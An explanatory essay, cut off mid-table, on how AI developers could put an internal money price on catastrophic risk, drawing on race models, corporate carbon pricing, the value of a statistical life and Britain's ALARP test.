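# Internal shadow prices on catastrophic risk at AI developers

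## What an internal price on catastrophic risk would be

An internal shadow price on catastrophic risk is a sum of money that an AI developer would count against a project for each small increase the project causes in the chance of a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk means the probability of an event that kills very large numbers of people, up to human extinction. AI could lead to such an event if someone used a model to build a biological weapon, or if developers lost control of a system they had built. The idea comes from companies that price their own carbon emissions.

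The price would matter, for example, when a developer decides whether to release a newly trained model now or test it for three more months. Releasing it now earns the company money and may take customers from its rivals, but it also slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe. The company keeps the revenue, while nearly all the people who would die in the catastrophe have no share in the company and no say in the release.

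Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from the firm's accounts. Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, with factory smoke as one of his examples. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, alongside others such as higher water and electricity bills near data centres. In the paper's account, AI firms capture the gains from building more powerful models but leave the cost of the risk out of their decisions about what to release and how far to scale.

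### The decision rule

Weighing a tiny chance of an enormous loss against a likely profit requires a common scale. The usual one is expected value, which is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a decision adds a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people alive will die, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. A one-in-a-million change in the probability of a stated catastrophe, called a micro-unit of risk here, is a convenient unit to price. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same unit for existential risk and calculates from a deliberately naive model that one more career in AI safety averts 49 micro-units.

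A shadow price is a money value that decision-makers use for something that has no market price. Nobody sells permission to endanger the world, so a developer would have to choose the value itself. The rule is then short: go ahead only if the net private gain exceeds the price per unit of risk times the added risk. In symbols,

*G* > *v* × Δ*r*

Here *G* is the extra profit the company expects from going ahead instead of taking a stated alternative, before counting any loss in a catastrophe. Δ*r* is the added risk in micro-units, and *v* is the price of one micro-unit. If there are several options, the company picks the one with the largest *G* − *v*Δ*r*. *G* and Δ*r* must be measured against the same alternative, because a team that measures its profit against never releasing, and its added risk against a world where a rival releases next week, can make almost anything look acceptable.

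Take a company with three options for a new model, and let the price be $100 million per micro-unit. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Gain over holding | Added risk | Charge for risk | Gain minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for three months | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release now | $400 million | 5 micro-units | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Release now with $60 million of extra safeguards | $340 million | 2 micro-units | $200 million | $140 million |

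Without a price, the company skips the safeguards and makes $400 million. With the price, releasing with safeguards is the best option, and releasing without them is worse than waiting. The safeguarded release is still best at any price between $20 million and $170 million per micro-unit. Below $20 million the safeguards cost more than the risk they remove, and above $170 million the company should wait. There is less room for error in the risk estimate. If the safeguarded release adds four micro-units instead of two, the charge at the original price is $400 million and waiting is better.

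A company that considers only its owners' interests already acts as if it put a low price on catastrophic risk. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would wipe out its entire value. One micro-unit of risk then costs the owners $1 million in expected value, but the safeguards are worth buying only if it costs them at least $20 million.

### What formal models suggest about its effect

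Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In their basic case, a developer's expected payoff is *σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *C*, where *σ* is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, *q* is the developer's chance of winning the race for a prize worth 1, *C* is its spending on computing power, and *d* is the developer's own loss from a disaster. Setting an internal price would mean using a larger *d* that includes other people's losses.

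How much that would change depends on the competition. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three rival labs. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the commercial stake of all three, so each lab bears only a third of the loss that its own haste inflicts on the industry. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The scenario's main inputs are judgments from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results therefore show how the forces interact and are not forecasts.

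In that scenario, the racing labs spend half their computing power on making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If every lab instead counts in full the hazard its own research adds, that share falls to 3.1 percent and the probability to 33 percent. An internal price would have roughly this effect if all three labs adopted it and set it to cover one another's losses. A common rule on research shares lowers the probability to 6 percent. The gap between 33 and 6 percent comes from the contest for market leadership, because a lab that counts its own risk still gains by arriving before the others. Gan also finds that restraint by a single lab achieves much less than the same restraint by all.

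The figure could be lower than 33 percent, though. The model counts only losses to the labs' own stakes, which leaves out nearly all of the harm in a catastrophe. A price that also covered the public's losses would be far higher and would slow the labs further.

### Appraisal prices, fees and tradable allowances

A company can apply the same price more or less strictly, and carbon pricing has terms for the different methods. *Internal carbon pricing scheme*, a glossary entry from EFRAG, the body that drafts the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, distinguishes a theoretical cost that a company uses to assess projects but does not charge from a fee that it charges a business unit for its emissions. EFRAG calls only the uncharged cost a "shadow price", but economists use the term more widely. *Internal carbon pricing*, from the Indian policy institute CEEW, adds internal trading,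 in which units buy and sell allowances among themselves.

A price used only for appraisal would appear as a line in the business case. In the example above, the business case for the bare release would show a loss of $100 million after the charge for risk. No money would move, and the executives could still approve the release.

With an internal fee, the finance department would take $200 million out of the product team's budget for a release with safeguards and $500 million for one without. The team would have its own reason to look for cheaper safeguards, but also a reason to argue that the risk is smaller than the estimate. According to CEEW, companies with a carbon fee spend the proceeds on low-carbon projects. An AI developer could similarly spend the proceeds of its fee on safety research.

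With a tradable allowance, the company first limits how much risk all its projects together may add in a year, say to ten micro-units. It divides these among its teams and lets them trade. A team that can earn $150 million from one more micro-unit will buy it from a team that can earn only $60 million, at a price in between. In optimisation, a shadow price is the value of relaxing a limit by one unit. Here it would be the extra profit the company could make by allowing an eleventh micro-unit, and trading should push the price of an allowance towards that value. If the company knew all its projects in advance, a fee set at the same level would select the same ones.

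The oil company BP tried such a system for greenhouse gases. It ran a pilot among 12 business units and planned to extend it to all 127. CFO magazine reported that in the first trade, the Foinaven oil field in the North Sea bought allowances for 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide at $17 a ton.

For existential risk, the idea has so far been only speculation. *Risk Contracts*, a LessWrong post, proposed giving every agent a budget of risk to spend, for example a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for each human alive in 2016, or about seven in a million for the whole species. A commenter objected that somebody has to choose the number, presumably by weighing costs against benefits. The objection is right, and it applies to companies too. Teams with an allowance don't need to know the price, but whoever sets the total has already made the trade-off.

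### How a risk ceiling differs

A risk ceiling is a maximum probability of harm that a company may not exceed, whatever the gain. The AI Futures Project gives the example of regulators requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent per month, as judged by outside assessors. The group admits that this is enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose the figure as one that companies might meet without falling behind China.

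The monthly limit of one percent is 10,000 micro-units. At the invented price of $100 million each, a company that used the whole limit would owe $1 trillion, so even that price would stop much that the ceiling permits. A price also gives a company a reason to keep reducing its risk, for example from 9,000 micro-units a month to 2,000, when it is already below the ceiling. But a company with enough to gain can always pay the price and carry on. Faivre and Cen say the same of taxes and count it as both a strength and a weakness, though the weakness matters more when the harm is irreversible.

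A price and a ceiling also respond differently to uncertainty, a contrast that goes back to the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 work on prices and quantities. A price fixes what a unit of risk costs and lets the total vary, while a ceiling fixes the hazard, so something else has to change when conditions differ from what was expected. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out that an AI company under a ceiling has to accept more delay if safety research turns out less productive than hoped.

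In the same paper's scenario, two development plans both meet a ceiling on monthly hazard and a limit of 12 months' delay, so the ceiling gives no basis for choosing between them. One plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe and costs customers 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The other leaves a 2 percent chance and costs them 13 percent. Gan reports risk and service value without converting one into the other, but a price on catastrophe would make the plans comparable. The safer plan is better if the catastrophe would cost more than about one and a half times the value of five years of AI services. Almost any serious valuation would favour that plan, because the catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

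Some economists would still not trust a price alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Weitzman and others for the view that standard expected-utility calculations break down under deep uncertainty about catastrophes, and that this justifies aggressive precaution. That is a good reason to add a ceiling on risk, but a weaker reason to drop the price, because without a price, risk below the ceiling would again cost nothing.

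### What the price needs in order to work

Besides the price itself, a developer needs an estimate of how much risk each decision adds. Such estimates are scarce. The AI Futures Project points out that a risk report on AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative estimates of risk, which a ceiling on a company's total risk would require. A price requires more detailed estimates because it applies to individual decisions.

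The price and the estimate then have to be used in a real decision, while the answer can still be no. Somebody also has to lose budget, pay or standing for ignoring the result. BP's emissions trading system was looser in this respect than it looked from outside. Victor and House (2006) interviewed managers and traders for *BP's emissions trading system* and found that no money changed hands when units traded permits. Observers nonetheless often credited the trading for the company's emissions cut of more than 10 percent between 1998 and 2001.

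No AI developer is known to have published a price of this kind, though one could exist in private. It would fit naturally in a frontier safety policy, in which a developer says how it will keep severe risks acceptable, generally by requiring certain safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how lawyers might word extinction as a risk factor in the share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI, but that disclosure would only warn investors, whereas an internal price would charge projects for their risk.

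The closest published figures are for what donors or society as a whole should spend to reduce existential risk, rather than what an AI developer should. In a forum thread, *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), participants discussed what donors should pay to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Several answers fell between $100 million and $1 billion, or $1 million to $10 million per micro-unit (a one-in-a-million reduction in risk). The person who started the thread later called those estimates off-the-cuff. They depend more on how much money the donors had and what else it could buy than on the size of the harm. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones considered society as a whole and found that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified.

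## What internal carbon prices have changed inside companies

Companies have tried internal prices on carbon far more than on any other harm. In 2024, more than 1,700 companies told CDP, a non-profit that collects corporate environmental data for investors, that they used an internal carbon price. That was almost 90 percent more than in 2021, according to Changemakr Asia. Almost two-thirds of these companies used the price only in appraisals.

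Companies can measure their emissions, so economists can check whether an internal carbon price changed them. Nobody will be able to check a price on catastrophic risk this way, so the record of carbon pricing is the nearest substitute for direct evidence.

### How companies choose the number

The most common kind of internal carbon price is an estimate of what governments will charge for emissions in the future. A company planning a cement works that will run for 40 years, for example, may include the expected charge in its calculations now. Other companies divide what they have already spent on cutting emissions by the tonnes saved. A company with an emissions target can instead set the price at the level where enough cleaner projects become worthwhile to meet the target.

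These methods can give very different prices even within one industry. *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance* (Lyu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compares what four carmakers reported to CDP in 2021. Volkswagen used about $500 a tonne, taken from the European Union's penalties for carmakers whose new cars emit too much, and applied it only to new passenger cars sold in Europe. Ford used about $32, the going price of an emissions allowance in the EU's trading system, and let its European plants trade allowances among themselves. Nissan calculated about $194 from the carbon its investments could save. Hyundai used about $30 for all its business units worldwide, rising steadily to about $100 by 2050, based on forecasts of carbon markets and regulation.

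Volkswagen's price was more than 15 times Ford's because Volkswagen was preparing for carbon costs on the cars it sold, while Ford was preparing for carbon costs at its factories. The gap doesn't measure how much each company cared about the climate.

In Lyu and colleagues' full sample, the average price was $49 a tonne and the median was $29. Health care companies had the highest average, $118, while energy companies, utilities and basic materials producers averaged between $32 and $42. A high price costs little in an industry that emits little, so the price alone is almost no evidence of what a company has given up. Similarly, an AI developer could announce a price of billions of dollars per micro-unit and lose nothing if its estimates of added risk stayed close to zero.

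### How much depends on outside policy

National policy explains a good part of how high companies set their internal carbon prices. In *National Climate Policies and Corporate Internal Carbon Pricing*, Bento, Gianfrate and Aldy used 380 observations from 2015 to 2017 to match companies based in countries with a carbon tax or trading system to similar companies elsewhere. Internal prices averaged $48 a tonne in the first group and $22 in the second, a difference of about $27 after rounding. Among companies that earned at least three-quarters of their revenue at home, the gap was about $16 and only weakly significant. The sample is narrow, as they acknowledge. Of the 1,249 large companies in CDP's 2016 data, about 600 used an internal price and only about 140 disclosed it.

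*External carbon costs and internal carbon pricing* (Trinks, Mulder and Scholtens, 2022) examined which companies use an internal carbon price. The odds were roughly four times higher for a company with operations under a carbon tax or trading system. The size of the gap between a country's emissions target and where its existing policies were taking it made no difference, even though a government with a wide gap will have to tighten its policies to meet its target, and a far-sighted company might be expected to prepare for that. Companies responded much more to existing charges and rules than to promised ones.

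Companies do look ahead to some extent. The prices disclosed in that study averaged $34 a tonne when an EU allowance cost well under €10. Companies may have expected allowances to become more expensive, as they later did. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Internal Carbon Pricing: Impact or Greenwashing?* suggests instead that some companies never applied the prices they disclosed.

Companies' use of internal prices can also fall when a government withdraws its support for climate policy. In June 2017 the United States announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. Lyu and colleagues compared American companies with matched companies elsewhere and found that the announcement lowered the share of American companies using an internal price by 11.8 percentage points. That is a large drop, since companies used a price in only about a quarter of company-years in the full sample. Among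 the American companies that kept a price, its level did not change significantly. Britain's net-zero law and Canada's federal carbon pricing system for industry, both from 2019, had no significant effect on adoption or price, but the data end in 2021, so companies had only two years to react.

### Emissions, profits and investment after adoption

The same study has the broadest evidence on results. It covers 2,024 listed companies that report to CDP, across 54 markets from 2014 to 2021. Of these companies, 697 adopted an internal price, and those without one serve as the comparison group.

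Direct emissions grew more slowly at companies with an internal carbon price, over the next year and over the next two years. Lyu and colleagues put the difference at 22 to 25 percent of the average growth rate, though the one-year result is only weakly significant. Neither the level of emissions nor emissions per dollar of revenue was lower. Among companies with a price, those with a higher one emitted less per dollar of revenue the following year but more in total.

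Adopters were also slightly less profitable. Their quarterly return on assets was about 0.05 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 1.8 percent, and their operating margin was about 0.4 points lower, compared with an average of 14 percent. The level of the price made no difference to either. If the price itself were reducing profits, a price of $100 should reduce them more than one of $10, so perhaps many companies adopted a price along with other climate measures that cost money. Adopters' shares did no better or worse than others, so investors seem not to have minded.

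The most direct sign that a price affected decisions is how American companies divided investment among their divisions. After adopting a price, companies favoured their most profitable divisions less. Lyu and colleagues suggest that capital moved from mature and possibly carbon-intensive businesses to newer ones. The effect was stronger at companies with small boards, which may find it easier to make such a change. The divisional data cover spending and profits but not emissions, so they don't show whether the money went to cleaner businesses.

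All these comparisons suffer from self-selection. Companies choose whether to report to CDP, and Lyu and colleagues deal with this by excluding those that don't. But companies also choose whether to adopt a price, and those that do already differ from those that don't. Companies with a science-based target (an emissions target in line with the goals of the Paris agreement) were about 14 percentage points more likely to use a price, and they would probably have slowed their emissions growth anyway. The emissions analysis controls for debt, cash, capital spending and the variability of earnings, but not for climate targets. The bias could also run the other way, because a company that expects its emissions to rise has more reason to adopt a price. On balance, the slower growth is more likely to overstate the price's effect than to understate it.

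Smaller studies have found more favourable results. *How does internal carbon pricing affect corporate environmental performance?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined 500 listed American companies and found that internal pricing cut emissions per employee by 13.5 percent and emissions per dollar of revenue by 15.7 percent. Both ratios can fall while a growing company's total emissions rise.

*Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* (2026) reports large cuts in total emissions at 57 companies between 2009 and 2021. It gives the reduction as "2.677 times", which cannot be a percentage cut because no company can cut its emissions by more than 100 percent, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. The longer period may partly explain why the result differs from that of Lyu and colleagues, who looked no more than two years ahead. A new furnace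 or power plant takes longer than that to plan and build. But companies with 13 years of unbroken data are also likely to be unusually committed. Taking part in an emissions trading system did not by itself lower emissions at these companies, but an internal price had a larger effect at those that took part.

### Why a link to investment matters

An internal carbon price is unlikely to change a company's emissions unless the company uses it in investment decisions. Wang (2023), in *The Impact of Internal Carbon Pricing on Corporate Carbon Performance*, found that introducing a price did not necessarily reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Where emissions did fall, it was because the company raised its capital spending. Wang concludes that companies should tie the price to capital budgeting, the process of choosing long-term investments.

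The EDHEC analysis supports the same conclusion. In 2016 CDP asked companies whether they had an internal price, whether it had changed any business decision, and whether they planned to build it into their business targets. The EDHEC analysis compared the answers with changes in each company's emissions per dollar of revenue two to three years later. Disclosing a price made no difference. Companies that said the price had affected decisions were somewhat more likely to have lowered their emissions by this measure, and the result was clearer for those that planned to build it into their targets. The answers were self-reported, and companies that set targets for their managers may be better run in other ways. Still, greener companies filling in the survey can't easily be the whole explanation, because merely having a price showed no benefit.

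The type of industry probably matters for the same reason. Lyu and colleagues cite a study by Byrd, Cooperman and Hickman that found no significant effect across its whole sample but did find one in industries with high emissions and high capital costs. A steelmaker's choice of furnace fixes its emissions for decades, so including a carbon price in that one calculation can matter a great deal. A consulting firm makes few decisions that affect its emissions for so long.

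### Charging people for what they use

Yale University tested whether a carbon price changes behaviour when people have to pay it. In 2015 it selected 20 campus buildings for a pilot and divided them into four groups, as Brown and Phung describe in *From budgets to boilers*. One group received only information about its energy use and emissions. The other three had money at stake, each under a different scheme. One scheme rewarded or charged buildings according to a target, another returned the revenue to buildings according to their performance, and the third directed part of the charge to energy-saving investments.

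The economists Kenneth Gillingham and Stefano Carattini and the law professor Daniel Esty, all then connected with Yale, wrote up the pilot's results in *Nature* in 2017. Esty told the Yale Daily News that the pilot showed that "when people have to pay for a harm, they work to reduce it." The pilot largely avoids the self-selection problem because Yale assigned the buildings to the schemes. It provides reasonable evidence that a charge can change how people run a building, but only weak evidence about the size of the effect, since each group had only about five buildings and the test lasted less than a year.

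One of the buildings was Kroon Hall, the new and very efficient home of Yale's environment school. Sue Wells, who ran the school's finances, wondered whether it would lose out for being the best building on campus. If a scheme compares each building with its own past, an efficient building with no cheap fixes left is at a disadvantage to a wasteful one that can earn money by fixing its heating. A company that charged each AI team only for increases over its own past risk would put its most careful team at the same disadvantage.

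Yale extended the charge to 259 buildings in July 2017, at $40 a tonne. At first it returned all the revenue, giving the largest refunds to the buildings that had cut their energy use most. It later stopped the refunds and put the money into a central fund for large projects to cut emissions. By then the scheme covered 273 of the university's 500 buildings. According to the Yale Daily News, coverage was low because energy use in the others was difficult to track.

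Microsoft has charged its divisions for their emissions since 2012, and in 2020 it extended the fee to emissions by its suppliers and customers. Its case is the closest to an AI developer's, because the fee was in force while the company raced to build data centres for AI. Microsoft's 2025 sustainability report put its total emissions for the 2024 financial year 23.4 percent above those of 2020, when it promised to be removing more carbon than it emits by 2030. Emissions from its own operations and the energy it bought had fallen by about 30 percent, but those elsewhere in its supply chain, which include the steel, concrete and chips in a data centre, had risen by about a quarter.

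Microsoft's energy use grew by 168 percent over the same period, so its emissions grew far more slowly than its business. The fee may have helped, though Microsoft also bought large amounts of clean electricity to meet its public promise. At the $15 a tonne Microsoft set in 2019, a million tonnes of emissions costs $15 million, and the company was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. A fee that small could hardly have stopped Microsoft from building them, though it can influence smaller decisions such as which concrete to buy.

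### Trading inside a company

In September 1998 BP's chief executive, John Browne, publicly promised to cut the company's greenhouse gas emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010. BP's trading system was meant to help meet that target. According to *BP's Emissions Trading System*, by Jeffrey Morgheim of BP, a pilot ran until the end of 1999 and the full system started in January 2000. Business units traded more than 1.5 million tons in the first year.

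BP reached the target nine years early. A BP slide in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016) shows emissions of 90 million tonnes in 1990, 95 million in 1998 and 81 million in 2001. The company then aimed to hold emissions flat, and it retired the target in 2008.

BP's emissions did fall, but trading probably caused little of the drop. The volume traded in the first year equalled only about 2 percent of the company's emissions. Victor and House concluded that the programme, in which no money changed hands, mainly made managers aware of ways to cut emissions that also saved money. They compared the system to a safety valve. BP's managers let the market run only until it cost more than the company would tolerate, which limited how high the price could rise.

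BP also shows that a company can cut emissions without an outside carbon price. In a statement published by the National Academies, BP noted that it had no economic incentive to cut emissions apart from its own goal. But its chief executive had made a public promise, and the company had potential savings that no one had yet looked for.

Where allowances are worth real money, trading them inside a company can increase carbon intensity. The EU gives emissions allowances to individual plants, so a company that owns several can move allowances between them. Before 2013 the EU gave away more than 90 percent of allowances for free, and afterwards only 43 percent. *Internal Carbon Markets and Carbon Emissions* (Kundu) compared firms in the system before and after this change. Subsidiaries whose parent companies could move allowances internally became 15 percent more carbon intensive relative to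 the other firms.

Kundu attributes the effect to a conflict of interest between managers and headquarters. A manager who cuts emissions ends up with spare allowances, but has less reason to make the effort if headquarters can give them to a struggling plant. The effect was concentrated in companies where headquarters would find monitoring harder, which fits this explanation. Kundu also tested for favouritism by headquarters and for a profitable shift of emissions to the plants best able to bear them, and found no support for either explanation.

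The same could happen with a tradable allowance for catastrophic risk. Suppose a team has an allowance of three micro-units and thinks it could find a way to release its model with only one. It has a reason to look for that way if it can sell the other two and keep the proceeds, but if it expects the company to give them to another team, it may do better to use all three. A company that wanted its teams to trade risk would therefore have to promise not to take back unused allowance, and keep that promise even when another team was desperate to release.

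### What would carry over to a harm that nobody can meter

The evidence on carbon suggests that an internal price is most likely to have an effect when somebody pays it, when it enters investment decisions, and when the company expects an outside charge. An AI developer could copy some of these conditions more easily than others.

A real charge is harder to copy. Yale left out 227 buildings because it could not easily track their energy use, and every AI project has a similar problem. A developer cannot measure how many micro-units a release added, so it would have to charge for an estimate. A product team could then lower its bill by disputing the estimate, an option that the manager of a well-metered building doesn't have. The developer could partly avoid this problem by charging for things that people can check, such as a skipped safety test or a safeguard that outside testers managed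 to break. Such a charge would be closer to Yale's, but it would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought to list.

The link between carbon prices and investment carries over best to AI developers. Their decisions about the size of a training run, the split of computing power between capabilities and safety research, and the release date are few, large and hard to reverse, like a steelmaker's choice of furnace. Both kinds of company also have to rely on forecasts, since a carbon price is applied to a planned factory before it is built. But once the factory is running, the company can compare its emissions with the forecast and improve its next one. A developer whose release does not end in catastrophe learns very little about whether the added risk was two micro-units or two hundred.

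AI developers neither face nor anticipate a government charge on each unit of catastrophic risk they add, as a carbon tax would impose on emissions, although liability or insurance might one day partly serve that purpose. The finding of Trinks and colleagues suggests that a government's declared aims would not be an adequate substitute. BP cut emissions without an outside charge, but many of its cuts paid for themselves. Some AI safeguards may too, such as better security, which also keeps a model out of competitors' hands. Holding back a finished model for three months usually does not, so an internal price would have to lead the company to act against its commercial interest.

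A price per unit encourages a company to cause less harm for each thing it does, but total harm can easily rise as the company grows, as Microsoft's record and the study by Lyu and colleagues show. If a developer halves the added risk of each release but makes four times as many releases, it doubles the total added risk. Slowing the growth of carbon emissions still helps, because each tonne avoided reduces the damage a little. Avoiding micro-units helps too, but a catastrophe needs to happen only once, so the developer would have to add up the risk from all its decisions and raise the price if the total kept growing.

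Outsiders would also need a different way to tell whether the price was working. The better evidence would be in internal company records, like those Lyu and colleagues used for divisional investment. These could show whether release dates moved after the price came in, whether computing power shifted to safety research, and whether the company ever turned down a profitable project because of the charge. Outsiders could not look for fewer catastrophes, and comparing adopters with their rivals would make the price look more effective than it was, because the first developers to adopt one would probably already be the most cautious.

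## How regulators and safety-critical industries price small risks of death

The nearest precedent for a price on catastrophic risk is the money value that regulators put on small risks of death, because both apply to a probability, whereas a carbon price applies to tonnes that companies can count. Regulators use this value to decide how much a factory, railway or power station must spend on safety. Nuclear regulators in the United States also put a price on each unit of radiation dose.

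### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, the group would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life (VSL), meaning what a group would together pay for small risk reductions that are expected to prevent one death among them. For each person, it is the payment divided by the reduction in risk:

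VSL = $900 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9 million

A person who would pay $900 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has not put a price on their own life, and might give up everything they own to avoid certain death. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes guidance on this from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The guidance limits the value of a statistical life (VSL) to small risks and rules out applying it to an identifiable person, so extending it to human extinction raises further problems.

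American agencies used to value a prevented death at the lost earnings and medical bills. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did this in 1982, when it proposed requiring employers to tell workers about the dangerous chemicals they handled. On that basis the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rejected it. OSHA appealed to Vice President George H. W. Bush, and an outside economist redid the calculation with the same expected number of deaths but a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $3 million, about ten times OSHA's figure. The benefits then exceeded the costs even if OMB was right about everything else, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

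Other agencies soon adopted the VSL. They had a good economic reason to do so, but a tenfold increase in the value of preventing a death also made their regulations easier to justify.

### Where the estimates come from

Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe jobs that need similar skills, and economists use the difference to estimate how much extra pay workers want for accepting the extra risk. In the mid-2010s the average American worker had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying from a job-related accident each year. At a VSL of $9 million, that risk is worth $360 a year in pay. Occasionally an employer pays the premium openly. Philadelphia Zoo gave its elephant handlers an extra $1,000 a year because elephants are the most dangerous animals for zookeepers.

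Economists usually have to separate the pay premium for risk from everything else that affects pay, which is difficult. Official records of workplace deaths may be incomplete, and a study may omit other factors that raise wages. The NRC also notes that people who stay alert in dangerous jobs, a trait it calls "coolheadedness", may be more productive, so some of their higher pay may be a reward for skill.

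Economists can also infer the value people place on safety from what they buy, for example how much less they pay for a house near a hazard. These estimates tend to be slightly lower than those from wages, partly because many purchases are all or nothing. Somebody who buys a smoke alarm for $30 might have been willing to pay $100, so the price shows only the minimum that the added safety is worth to them.

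In a survey, researchers can describe exactly the risk they are interested in. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and according to the NRC they find it particularly hard to say what a very small change in risk is worth to them. An AI developer would face an extreme form of this problem if it asked the public what they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

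In 2003, the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed wage studies from countries including Australia, India, Japan and Britain, and found values of a statistical life ranging from $200,000 to $69 million. Some of that range reflects differences in income, since richer people pay more for safety, and some reflects differences in method.

American agencies nonetheless use similar figures. The NRC converted five agencies' values to 2014 dollars and found that they ranged from $8.6 million to $9.3 million. The agencies rely on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The NRC got its own figure, $9.0 million, by averaging the Transportation Department's $9.3 million and the Environmental Protection Agency's $8.7 million.

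The Transportation Department's value of a statistical life rose from $2.5 million in 1993 to $5.8 million in 2007 dollars after a review of newer research. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date online, gives $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. The increase since 2012 comes from a formula that tracks prices and real incomes. The earlier increases came mostly from economists changing their minds about the evidence, which suggests that any developer setting a price on risk should expect to revise it substantially.

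Agencies generally use the same average value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone. The Environmental Protection Agency once tested a VSL 37 percent lower for people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution, but abandoned it after a public outcry over the "senior discount". In 2026, parts of the US government began to move away from assigning any dollar value to lives.

### Britain's much lower figure

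British regulators use the "value of a prevented fatality" in the same role as the VSL. In 2016 it was £1.83 million, or about $2.5 million at the time, roughly a quarter of the $9.9 million the US Department of Transportation used that year. British incomes are lower than American ones, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

The main reason is that the British government relies on surveys about road accidents, because British wage studies have given unstable results. The official figure is based on a survey of only 167 people. The researchers asked people what they would pay to avoid a fairly minor injury, and separately what risk of death they would accept in a treatment that might cure an injury. Combining the two answers gives a value for preventing a death. These questions are easier to answer than a direct one about a one-in-a-million risk of death, which the researchers avoided,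 but an error in either answer carries through to the final value.

Philip Thomas and Ian Waddington, who study industrial safety, argued that the right figure was £16 million to £22 million, about nine to twelve times the official one. Economists who worked on the survey had already defended its method against earlier criticism by Thomas. A value between the official figure and Thomas and Waddington's range is more plausible than either. The official figure looks too low, given the size of the sample and how far it falls below the American value, but their range is around two to three times the American value, even though the United States is richer.

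A tenfold disagreement about the price can change a decision. In the example of the AI release with safeguards, the best choice stayed the same over an eightfold range of prices, which is unusually wide, but a tenfold disagreement could still have changed it. The British economists disagreed this much even though they were pricing ordinary road deaths, about which people know a great deal.

### ALARP, step by step

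British law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Employers may therefore have to adopt a safety measure even if it costs more than its benefit is worth. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed.

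A company starts with the cost of a safety measure in money, time and trouble. According to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, the cost may include profit lost while a power station is shut. If the station was going to shut for maintenance anyway, only the extra days count. Whether the company can afford the measure makes no difference. An AI developer applying the same test could count the revenue it loses by delaying a release, but could not argue that it lacked the money for the measure.

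Analysts then calculate the benefit by multiplying the reduction in the chance of an accident by the monetary value of the harm. The harm includes deaths and injuries, and usually cleanup costs and other damage outside the site.

The company then multiplies the value of the benefit by a disproportion factor, and may refuse the safety measure only if it costs more than the result. No court has said what the factor should be. The usual rules of thumb come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is high. HSE still lists these figures as a starting point but leaves the judgement to each case.

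British regulators also treat risks differently according to their size, dividing them into three zones: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* put the top of the tolerable zone at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Risks below about 1 in a million a year are broadly acceptable. A company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk in the unacceptable zone, so the price applies only to risks below that zone. ONR rarely presses for improvements in the broadly acceptable zone, but the legal duty to make them still applies there.

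Take an invented chemical plant where an accident would kill 50 people living nearby. A new safety system would lower the chance of the accident from 6 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000, for the 20 years the plant has left. It would cost £400,000. The expected number of deaths prevented is

50 × (5/100,000) × 20 = 0.05

At £1.83 million per death, this is worth £91,500. Whether the company must install the system depends on the factor and on the value of a death.

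| Value of a prevented death | Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend | Must it install the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.83 million | 1 (ordinary cost-benefit test) | £91,500 | No |
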